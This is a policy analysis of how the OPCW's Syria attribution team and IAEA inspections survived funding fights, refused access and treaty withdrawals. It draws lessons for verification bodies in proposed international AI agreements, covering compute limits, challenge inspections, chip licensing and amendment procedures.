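The first test came in November 2018, five months after the vote on attribution, when the OPCW voted on its budget for 2019. According to the Gulf Times, it had never voted on a budget before and did so only because Russia and Iran insisted. The draft raised spending by 3.6 percent, to just under €70 million, including €2 million to €2.5 million to help pay for the new team of ten specialists. Kazakhstan's ambassador, Magzhan Ilyassov, said the team should get no funding and that the OPCW would "continue to disintegrate and fall apart". The budget passed by 99 votes to 27.

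Russia tried again a year later and did worse. The 2020 budget of almost €71 million passed by 106 votes to 19, with China and Syria among those opposed, according to Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe*.

With 125 states voting, the 2020 budget needed 84 votes in favour, so 42 votes against would have defeated it. Opponents of the IIT would have needed 84 of the same 125 votes to close it outright. A budget vote therefore halves the number of states they have to win over. Like a renewal, it also falls on a fixed date, and the money stops if the members cannot agree.

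The table shows how close opponents came in these two votes and in two others on attribution. The last two columns assume that the total number of states voting yes or no would have stayed the same.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Votes against needed to block | Opponents fell short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of the IIT, June 2018 | 82 | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Budget for 2019, November 2018 | 99 | 27 | 43 | 16 |
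| Budget for 2020, November 2019 | 106 | 19 | 42 | 23 |
| Suspension of Syria, April 2021 | 87 | 15 | 35 | 20 |

At least 17 states that had not voted for the IIT in June 2018 voted that November for a budget that paid for it, probably because the team accounted for only about 3 percent of the total. Voting no also meant voting against inspections of chemical plants and help for developing countries, and a defeat could have left the whole organisation unable to operate. If the members had voted on the IIT's money separately, the result would probably have been closer to the June vote that created the team.

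Russia and Iran may also have miscalculated by asking for a vote. Until 2018 the members had adopted budgets by consensus, so a single state could have held up the IIT's funding by withholding its agreement. Once the members started voting, Russia needed more than 40 allies to do the same.

The OPCW has since moved to two-year budgets, so the question comes up less often, although members can still revise the second year's figures.

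### Reliance on voluntary money

The regular budget pays for only a small part of the work in Syria. In November 2025 the Conference approved regular budgets of €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027. In the same decision, the OPCW (2025) affirmed that its Syria missions "shall be primarily funded from voluntary contributions". The Conference also created a Special Fund for the Syria Mission and gave it €438,498 from the 2023 surplus, equal to about half of one percent of the 2026 budget.

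The rules for this fund combine a standing mandate with a renewable one. The fund stays open until the Conference closes it, but the Conference has to approve every new payment into it, so the fund could exist for years with no money in it.

Most of the money comes from a separate trust fund, to which governments had given or pledged €64 million by March 2026, according to the OPCW. The donors were the European Union and 28 states, nearly all of them Western governments or allies of the United States. They did not include Russia, China, India or any African state. Britain added €585,000 in September (Ali, 2026, *UK provides €585,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*), and Germany gave €1.4 million in November (Hadawe, 2026, *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*). Each of these gifts was larger than all the members' combined contributions to the new fund.

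Voluntary contributions are useful when opponents of the IIT try to block the budget, because they cannot vote those contributions down. But a donor can stop giving at any time without anyone else's agreement. Voluntary funding also lets critics say that Syria's accusers are paying the investigators. There is no evidence that donors changed a finding, but the donor list makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

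The IIIM, the UN body that collects evidence on Syria for prosecutors, was first funded by voluntary contributions. In December 2019, the General Assembly moved it to the UN's regular budget over Russia's objections. The change spread its costs across more states but exposed it to the UN's cash shortages.

### The American arrears

In October 2026 the Washington Post reported that the United States had paid only about 20 percent of its OPCW dues for the year, according to Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The policy was hard to reconcile with the State Department's own assessment, noted by Stricker (2026) in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, that the two agencies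 affected directly advance American national security.

On 23 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget. Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that most of the gap came from American arrears and that the destruction of munitions in Syria might have to pause. Dallafior put the unpaid dues at about €20 million and ordered every branch of the Secretariat to pause operations from 1 December while it reviewed its plans for 2027, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported a further warning that operations could stop from 1 January.

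The OPCW's reserve for late payments has a target size of only €8 million to €9 million, less than half of the gap. The United States normally pays about 22 percent of members' dues, which would be roughly €17.6 million for 2026. If it had still paid only a fifth of that by November, it owed about €14 million. Other members were behind too, and a year earlier the Conference had called on 32 states in arrears to pay.

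There is no sign that the United States wanted to stop attribution. It had helped to create the IIT, and in 2019 its ambassador to the OPCW, Kenneth Ward, accused Russia of a central role in covering up Syria's use of chemical weapons. But if investigators cannot travel, the effect on their work is the same whatever the reason. In 2018 Russia failed to remove €2.5 million from the budget, even with 26 other states voting alongside it. The United States created a much larger shortfall by not paying its contribution, which required no vote.

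The treaty does little to stop a member from withholding its dues. A member loses its vote only once it is two years behind, so a large payer can do a great deal of damage before it faces any penalty, and the penalty doesn't bring in any money. A state that pays more than a fifth of the budget has something close to a veto over how much work the organisation can do, even though the treaty gives it no veto over decisions.

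### Getting into Syria

Assad's government refused to deal with the IIT before the team started work. Arias, then Director-General, told members in 2019 that Syria did not recognise the decision that created the team or any of its effects. Syria's deputy foreign minister, Faysal Mekdad, had written that Syria would not give the team's members visas. In two letters that May, he also objected to letting them see confidential information about Syria's chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW: Syrian Regime Refuses Access to Chemical Weapons Investigators*.

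The IIT could not enforce Syria's duty to cooperate, so it worked from outside the country for five and a half years, until Assad fell.

The standing mandate may even have made it easier for Syria to refuse entry to the IIT. Syria and Russia had both opposed the team and could not close it. Letting it in would have weakened their claim that it was illegal and might have helped it find evidence. Syria had risked little by admitting the JIM, which Russia had helped create and could end, and had gained some credit for cooperating before each renewal.

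A government that blocks a renewable investigation limits what the investigators find, and its allies can then cite the thin results as a reason to let the mandate lapse. The mandate of the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) had no renewal date, so Syria's refusal to give it access could only delay its work. When Syria's new authorities offered full access in 2025, the team still existed and knew which records to ask for.

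The change affected every stage of investigation leading to an attribution. According to the OPCW, its inspectors visited eight sites that Syria had never declared and took 15 samples at three of them. In November 2025 they resumed interviews inside Syria to establish whether particular attacks had happened. The next month they visited the scene of an alleged attack near Aleppo to collect samples and other evidence. They also asked the government for military logs, flight records, and information about a device allegedly linked to an incident at Tallet al-Kbayneh in May 2019.

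Russia then objected to evidence from inside the country. Nebenzia told the Security Council that armed groups had held many of the sites and air strikes had damaged others, so nobody could guarantee where new samples or documents had come from. He called new inspections unjustified and urged the OPCW to analyse the material it already had. He has a point about the condition of the sites, but in 2017 Russia's main complaint about Khan Shaykhun was that investigators never went there, and an armed group also controlled that site. It is hard to see what evidence would satisfy both objections.

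The new access depended on Assad losing the war, which no mandate could have brought about. If he had stayed in power, the IIT would presumably still be working from abroad.

### The dispute over Douma

Opponents can also try to persuade people that an investigation's findings are false. They have focused on the findings about the attack on Douma in April 2018. The FFM investigated it first, and in March 2019 concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

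Two former inspectors disputed how the OPCW had reached this conclusion. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had studied the two chlorine cylinders found in Douma. In an assessment that leaked in May 2019, he concluded that someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which would suggest a staged attack. Brendan Whelan, a chemist, had worked on the FFM's first draft report in 2018. In an internal email that June, he complained that managers' edits misrepresented the evidence by overstating the case for chlorine, leaving out how low the measured traces were, and dropping a discussion of symptoms that did not seem to fit chlorine.

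WikiLeaks published the email in November 2019, the weekend before that year's budget vote. Russia has relied on the dispute ever since. Nebenzia called the report a forgery and said the OPCW had punished the inspectors for seeking the truth.

The OPCW answered that both men had reached their conclusions without all the evidence. In February 2020 Arias said that Henderson had assisted the FFM but was not a member of it. Henderson disputes this and says he was part of the mission. Arias also said that Whelan had left the organisation in August 2018, before the FFM did most of its work on the case. After he left, the FFM interviewed more witnesses, analysed more samples and consulted outside engineers. Investigators appointed by Arias found that both men had broken confidentiality rules. In 2019 France's delegate, Tiphaine Jouffroy, defended the Douma investigation as "independent and impartial",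 according to Qantara.

The OPCW's point about timing is reasonable, since a draft from June 2018 should differ from a final report that came out nearly nine months later, and editing alone does not show that anyone falsified the report. But an inquiry into who leaked documents could not establish whether the inspectors were right about the cylinders or the symptoms. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, wanted the organisation to hear the inspectors out. In October 2020 Western members of the Security Council voted to stop him from addressing the Council on the subject, which probably helped Russia more than his speech would have.

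In January 2023 the IIT gave a better answer, which dealt with Henderson's claim directly. It re-examined the physical evidence, commissioned its own experts and considered whether someone had staged the scene. It rejected that explanation and concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people it could name. The report could not satisfy people who distrust the OPCW as a whole, because the IIT, like the FFM, is part of it. But the evidence for a chlorine attack from the air is now much stronger than the evidence for staging.

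Governments continued to support the IIT after the leaks. Days after WikiLeaks published the email, seven more states voted for the budget than the year before. If the IIT's mandate had needed renewal by the Security Council, a dispute like this would have given Russia a defensible reason to veto it, and the IIT might not have existed by 2023 to re-examine the case.

However, the OPCW could also get away with being slow and defensive because critics could not threaten the mandate. It could have asked outside scientists to hear the two inspectors in 2019, when the dispute was doing the most harm. A renewal debate might have forced it to do so, but might also have ended the whole investigation.

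### Elections to the Executive Council

Russia has failed four times in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council of the OPCW, the organisation whose decision it opposed. It lost its seat in 2023, with 65 votes when it needed 66. It got 56 votes in 2024 and 51 in 2025, while Slovenia and Slovakia won seats with 122 and 107, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. In November 2026 it got 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, as UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026) reported.

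The invasion of Ukraine probably explains these results better than the argument over Syria does. The results matter because the Council is the first body to consider the IIT's reports and also reviews the draft budget before it goes to the Conference. A government that loses enough support among OPCW members can lose its place on the body that handles compliance, whereas Russia's seat on the Security Council is permanent.

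Russia's representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said after the 2026 vote that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the Council's seats. He complained that this changes the principles on which the convention was built (Telyashev, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). More than a third means at least 14 of the 41 seats, enough to block any decision that needs 28 votes. If Tarabrin's count is right, these states can stop the Council from acting against the IIT, but they need up to 14 more votes to pass anything.

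Russia can also argue from the treaty text. The convention gives Eastern Europe five seats and provides that one should, "as a rule", go to the member with the region's most significant chemical industry, which is presumably Russia. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, but the members have now made the same exception four times in a row.

Without its seat, Russia has lost influence over the Council's routine business, but it still has a vote in the Conference, where it can oppose the budget and propose changes to the IIT's mandate. Losing the seat makes obstruction harder in the short term. Over time, it could also make it easier for Russia to dismiss Council decisions it had no part in.

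### Treaty-based inspections in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a stronger legal position than the IIT. It inspects Iran under a safeguards agreement that Iran signed, so Iran cannot claim, as Syria did about the IIT, that other governments imposed the inspectors by vote. The agreement stays in force without renewal as long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

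Iran had reduced the inspectors' access before 2025. In 2021 it stopped allowing the additional inspections it had accepted under the nuclear deal, and in 2022 it removed some of the IAEA's cameras. These steps left the basic safeguards agreement in place.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed its main nuclear sites. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA and requiring its Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections. The inspectors who had stayed in Tehran through the fighting left in early July.

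Iranian officials said the Board's decision had given Israel an excuse to attack, and that normal inspection rules did not cover facilities that another country had just bombed. The second complaint had a practical basis, since the sites could be dangerous and the IAEA had no established procedure for inspecting them. But the safeguards agreement did not let Iran suspend its obligations on its own.

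In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. After UN sanctions returned later that month, Iran said it could not continue, and it formally ended the arrangement in November, when the Board again demanded information. By then the IAEA had carried out about a dozen inspections at undamaged facilities, including the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, but had not returned to the bombed enrichment sites.

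IAEA inspectors could therefore no longer confirm where the material that mattered most, Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, was or how much had survived the attacks. Iran had about 440 kilograms of it beforehand, enough by the IAEA's yardstick for around ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriches it further. The problem continued into 2026, and that June the Security Council heard a warning that the stalemate was creating an oversight vacuum.

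Treaty text still gave the IAEA some advantages. The Board could find Iran in noncompliance without a new mandate, and the Director General had to keep reporting on what inspectors could not see. Iran also let inspectors into some places, which is more than Assad's government did for the IIT. Yet the legal basis made little difference at the sites where access was most important, because inspectors cannot locate uranium just by establishing that a government has broken its agreement.

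### Leaving the treaty

A government can end its obligations altogether by withdrawing from the treaty. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. IAEA inspectors soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

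The treaty allows a member to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the other members and the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme.

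That agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of the year, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because only one day of the original notice remained. The other members have never formally agreed whether this was valid. At later conferences the chair avoided the question by holding North Korea's nameplate in safekeeping instead of placing it at a seat or removing it.

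The uncertainty did not lead North Korea to readmit the inspectors, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions and later created the panel that Russia ended in 2024, so a renewable investigation took over part of the work of a permanent one.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave on similar terms, with 90 days' notice. None has, and Syria did not try even after the IIT named its air force. Leaving would have gained Assad little, because the Security Council had separately ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons in 2013, and the OPCW could presumably have kept investigating attacks from the years when Syria was a member. Leaving would also have looked like an admission that Syria wanted to use chemical weapons again.

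The IIT's standing mandate protected it well against opponents who needed votes. They needed at least a third of the votes cast to block the budget and two-thirds to close the team, and they never came close to either. The mandate gave much less protection against governments that could act alone, by refusing visas or withholding dues. Treaty text has the same limitation, as Iran and North Korea showed. It makes refusal a clearer breach, but a member can still keep inspectors out and can usually leave the treaty.

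## What proposals for AI agreements say about verification bodies

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement on AI has a body that can investigate a breach. Governments have created a scientific panel at the UN and negotiated a human rights convention through the Council of Europe, but neither gives anyone the power to establish who broke a rule. Only researchers have proposed designs for a body that could.

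### The UN panel and the Council of Europe convention

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires the panel's 40 members to summarise existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They have no power to inspect data centres or demand documents, and military AI is outside their remit. The UN has to provide their secretariat from existing resources, though donors can also contribute if they do so publicly.

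Under the resolution, the Assembly "may" decide during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether to continue even this modest panel. The resolution doesn't end the panel if the Assembly makes no decision. But the Assembly also appoints the members, whose three-year term ends on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Without new appointments, the panel would still exist but have no members, much like the UN's expert panel on Iran in 2026.

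The United States objected when the Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026. The Inquirer reported that the US delegate, Lovelace, said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about how the UN had chosen the members. A government that objects to a panel that reviews research will presumably object more to one that names violators.

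The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024 and calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. By September 2026 the convention had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Signing alone does not bind a government to the terms. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, three of which must come from Council of Europe members. The European Union, which is not a member, ratified it in May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that ratification but gives no date on which the convention takes effect for the EU.

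The convention relies on its parties to report on themselves. Each must tell a Conference of the Parties what it has done to apply the convention, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but it has no inspectors. The convention also does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt work that protects national security, an exemption that might cover some of the most powerful AI systems.

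The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. Its powers come from EU law and apply to companies that offer models in the EU, so it cannot investigate whether a foreign government has kept a promise.

### What attribution would mean for AI

According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has described AI verification as independently confirming how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. Attribution also requires establishing who is responsible for a breach.

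Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans until it is safe to do so. The ban is part of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. If a whistleblower reported a run above the limit and inspectors confirmed it, the inspectors would then have to find out which developer ran it, in whose territory, and whether the government knew.

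The developer of an AI model may not own the data centre where it was trained. Cloud companies rent out chips, and the customer could be a shell company. Investigators would need billing records, access logs and the training code, most of which the suspects would hold.

It can be just as unclear in whose territory an activity takes place. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. If the activity is banned research, their draft makes each of the three governments responsible for preventing the part in its own territory. A single training run could also use chips in several countries. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assume that developers will be able to spread training across many data centres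 with little loss of efficiency.

Investigators will probably find it hardest to establish what the government knew. Under international law, a company's actions do not automatically count as the state's. Scher and colleagues' draft would require governments to prohibit runs above the limit and to halt and report any they discover. A government that knew of a run and kept quiet would have broken a separate duty, but proving that it knew might require internal messages or a witness. In Syria, the IIT could identify the aircraft's operators but not who had given the order.

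Under the draft, if a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, so investigators would not have to prove its motive.

Visits would often come late, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach the limit. At the same efficiency, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000. A hidden site of that size could finish its run and delete the logs before anyone asked to visit.

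The draft requires governments to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including serial numbers where available, and to update the register every 90 days. Investigators who found a chip with a registered serial number could look up where it was supposed to be.

Harack and colleagues describe a more ambitious system, in which a data centre continuously produces cryptographic commitments, sealed records that its operator cannot later change without detection. Inspectors could compare these with the original data at a neutral site, without learning the developer's secrets. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules for data centres this way after about five years of serious effort. Inspectors could use the commitments to check what a declared data centre had done, but a secret data centre would not produce any.

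### Three proposals and six questions

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the fifteen articles of Scher and colleagues' draft. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) starts from a similar limit on computing and asks how such an agreement should end. The table compares these two proposals with the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, who leave most of the questions open because they deliberately take no position on whether verification needs an international institution.

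| Question | Scher and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may open an inquiry? | Any party can raise a concern, but the Executive Council must approve an inspection | Left open | Silent |
| Who decides on a breach? | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Left open | Silent |
| By what vote? | Consensus | Left open, with a warning about consensus on chip licences | Silent on breaches |
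| How long does the mandate last? | No end date | Left open | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Who pays? | Members of the Executive Council | Left open | Silent |
| How can the power end? | Amendment by consensus of the Executive Council | Left open | Expiry or an agreement to terminate |

### Inspections that the accused can block

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government that suspects another of breaking the agreement notifies that government, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The Council can also propose one itself, for example after an analysis by the agreement's technical body. Once the Council approves, the accused government must admit inspectors within 24 hours, though it has a say in choosing them. No country has to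 accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. If the illegal run took place in a third country, the two could have inspectors there within a day. But either could block an inspection on its own territory. The ICAO Council's rules exclude parties to a dispute from decisions about it. The draft has no such rule for Council members, so a member could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

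Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power as realistic. No agreement would work without both countries, and they argue that it can adapt faster if few governments have to approve changes. They expect other powerful states might join the Council, but every new member would add another veto.

The draft also relies less on joint inspections than the OPCW does. The United States and China would each verify compliance using their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned. Any party with "credible evidence" of a serious violation could then take what the draft calls Protective Actions without the Council's prior approval. These include sabotage and air strikes, which parties should use only as a last resort. The Council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus, so a member that had ordered a strike could block criticism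 of it.

In this design, each powerful state decides for itself who has violated the agreement. That may suit two governments that would distrust a shared report anyway. Smaller countries would be worse off, since the technical body doesn't have to give them the same information and they might have to choose between an American account and a Chinese one.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a companion to Scher and colleagues' text and shares much of its wording, but it would let a majority of a 15-member council approve a challenge inspection. The draft appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and the other ten members would be elected. If everyone voted, eight members could send inspectors to the United States or China over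 that country's objection. It is unclear whether either country would join on those terms.

Harack and colleagues consider whom the inspectors would check, a question that comes before voting. An international body could verify developers' activities directly, or it could check whether each country's own regulator was doing so, as international organisations do for civil aviation. Harack and colleagues expect the countries under inspection to prefer the indirect method because it protects their secrets. Its drawback for attribution is that investigators who want to know whether a government was aware of an illegal run cannot rely on that government's own regulator to tell them.

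### Vetoes built into chips

Governments could also build a voting rule into the hardware. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that work only with a digital licence. Several governments could each hold part of the key needed to issue a licence, so that none could license chips alone.

If every key holder has to agree to issue a licence, each has a veto. An attack that destroyed a single holder's key could also stop all future licences. Harack and colleagues therefore want governments to consider systems in which some of the holders can issue a licence without the rest.

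When a vote to approve an inspection fails, the suspected country carries on as before. Licensing could reverse that default. If chips needed new licences regularly and the key holders could not agree to issue them, the suspect's chips would stop working. An accused government would then have a reason to let inspectors in. But a hostile key holder could also shut down the chips of a country that had done nothing wrong.

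A country can leave the agreement more easily if it controls its own licensing system, because it can keep using its chips. If it depends on a system abroad, it may lose the use of them. Scher and colleagues mention similar locks as options for governments worried about withdrawal, along with kill switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, but they left both out of their draft.

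### Duration, money and withdrawal

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend the text, and only by consensus. The United States and China would therefore each have a reverse veto, since either could stop the other from abolishing the inspectors' powers.

Either government could still cut off the inspectors' funding. Only Council members have to contribute, so at first the two governments would pay for everything. The Council adopts the budget by consensus, so either one could block a new budget, and the draft has no rule for continuing the previous budget in a deadlock. By contrast, opponents of the IIT needed a third of the votes cast when they tried to defeat the OPCW's budget.

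The Council also appoints the head of the technical body, the Director-General, by consensus for a four-year term. A mandate with no end date would therefore still depend on recurring decisions that either country could block. The companion draft divides the cost among all parties, on a scale derived from the one the UN uses for its budget, and lets the council appoint a Director-General by a two-thirds majority.

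Scher and colleagues' draft lets the Director-General change the limits on training immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Finke wants the whole agreement to end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing the limits, such as progress in preventing misuse. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. Finke leaves the final decision to governments because the organisation might set conditions that some of them found too lax or too strict. If unanimity looked unlikely, the agreement could name a smaller group whose approval would be enough.

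Finke sees two risks in a fixed end date. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare to expand immediately afterward, and anyone who wants to influence governments knows when to apply pressure. Finke is discussing limits on AI, but the same date would presumably end the inspectors' authority too. An investigation that began in the fourth year might still be running when governments had to decide whether to extend the agreement.

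Finke also says that one possible condition for ending the limits, the creation of a joint global AI project, could work much like a reverse veto. If the agreement could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

Both proposals let a country withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its interests, but Finke suggests four months' notice and Scher and colleagues require twelve. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead.

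Either period is short for an investigation, given that the IIT needed 21 months for Kafr Zeita. The proposal by Scher and colleagues partly makes up for this by requiring a country to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. The country would also remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving.

### What the drafters take from the OPCW and the IAEA

The chemical and nuclear treaties have shaped proposals for AI since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drew on both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined the IAEA's methods one by one as a possible guide for AI.

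Scher and colleagues cite precedents for almost every article but warn that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to something, not that it will work. They take challenge inspections and the procedure for clarifying suspicions from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but halve the procedure's ten-day deadline for a reply because AI moves quickly.

However, they reversed the convention's default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. Their commentary presents the convention as the model but doesn't mention this difference.

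Scher and colleagues say their Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board can decide by majority. In 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance over some members' objections, which a Council that needed consensus could not have done.

Scher and colleagues discuss vetoes mainly as protection for the agreement. They argue that a consensus rule makes it harder for governments to weaken the limits under short-term pressure. This is true of amendments, but the rule also makes the inspection powers harder to use.

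The draft draws on the IAEA's experience that inspectors need intelligence from governments, which helped the agency uncover undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. The agency has ways for people to report violations, but its rules don't protect informants from their own governments. The draft tries to fix this by banning retaliation and requiring parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. For AI, these protections may matter more than the right to inspect, because an employee could testify about what a government knew even after the logs were gone.

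Finke argues that states accepted intrusive IAEA inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and expects governments that feared AI as much to accept similar limits on their sovereignty. Harack and colleagues are more concerned with a practical difficulty that the IAEA has long faced. Member governments must see enough of an inspectorate's work to trust it, but they will not trust it with their secrets if too much information leaks.

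## What an AI treaty should fix in its text and what it should leave open

The OPCW can still attribute chemical attacks under treaty articles that diplomats finished in 1992, partly because sarin and chlorine have not changed since then. AI changes much faster, so rules that suit one year's models may be useless two years later. A finding that takes 21 months, as the one on Kafr Zeita did, may also come too late for anyone to act on. The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty whose investigators they could not stop.

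### How fast a treaty can change its technical rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its general rules in its articles and most of the technical detail in annexes. A single vote against an amendment to the articles defeats it. Members can change the annexes by a simpler procedure, as long as the change is only administrative or technical:

- A member proposes a change, and the Director-General assesses it within 60 days.
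- The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
- If the Council recommends the change, it counts as approved unless a member objects within another 90 days.
- If a member objects, the Conference decides at its next session by its usual two-thirds majority.
- An approved change normally binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it. Governments don't have to ratify it.

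If nobody objects and every step takes its full time, the procedure takes about a year.

The first change to the lists of chemicals followed the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. None of them was on Schedule 1, the list of chemicals under the strictest controls. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not ask to add them to the treaty because they wanted to protect their sources and avoid advertising a new weapon.

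| Date | Step | Months since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose listing two families of Novichoks | 7 |
| January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the proposal by consensus | 10 |
| April 2019 | Russia objects | 13 |
| November 2019 | The Conference approves the proposal and a shortened Russian one by consensus | 20 |
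| June 2020 | The new listings take effect | 27 |

Russia objected to the Novichok listings after the Council rejected its rival list. The objection delayed the listings by roughly eight months, since they could otherwise have taken effect in about October 2019. Russia then dropped the most disputed group of chemicals from its own proposal, and all the members accepted the rest.

The convention did not say when members had to declare facilities that already handled the newly listed chemicals, so the Secretariat worked out a deadline of 2 October 2020, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Australia changed its regulations in time for June 2020, as its safeguards office, ASNO, reported in *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. But the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule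 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the change took effect for Canada, almost three years after the attack.

The delay did little harm, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The Salisbury attack in March 2018 was already illegal before the Novichoks were listed. Listing them only brought them under the rules on declarations and routine inspections.

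Scher and colleagues include a similar general ban in their draft AI treaty, under which governments promise not to allow activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This would be harder to apply than the chemical ban, which anyone who sprays a nerve agent on a door handle has plainly broken. Investigators could rarely tell from a single training run whether it brought superintelligence closer, so they would depend much more on numerical limits, which go out of date.

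Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, it would fall to about a twelfth in 27 months, the time it took to list the Novichoks. A developer could stay just under the draft's limit of 10^24 operations and train a model that would have needed about 1.2 × 10^25 when the treaty began. The draft would restrict AI research to slow this decline, but a single discovery could still make the limits too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. Their yearly figure comes from older trends, and AI has probably been improving faster in 2026.

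Training may also become the wrong thing to limit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without another training run.

So the numbers belong in an annex, and the annex needs a faster amendment procedure than the chemical convention's. The convention is a better model for what to exclude from that procedure. Members can use its procedure to update a list of chemicals quickly, but not to change the rules on challenge (surprise) inspections or two sections of the annex on confidentiality.

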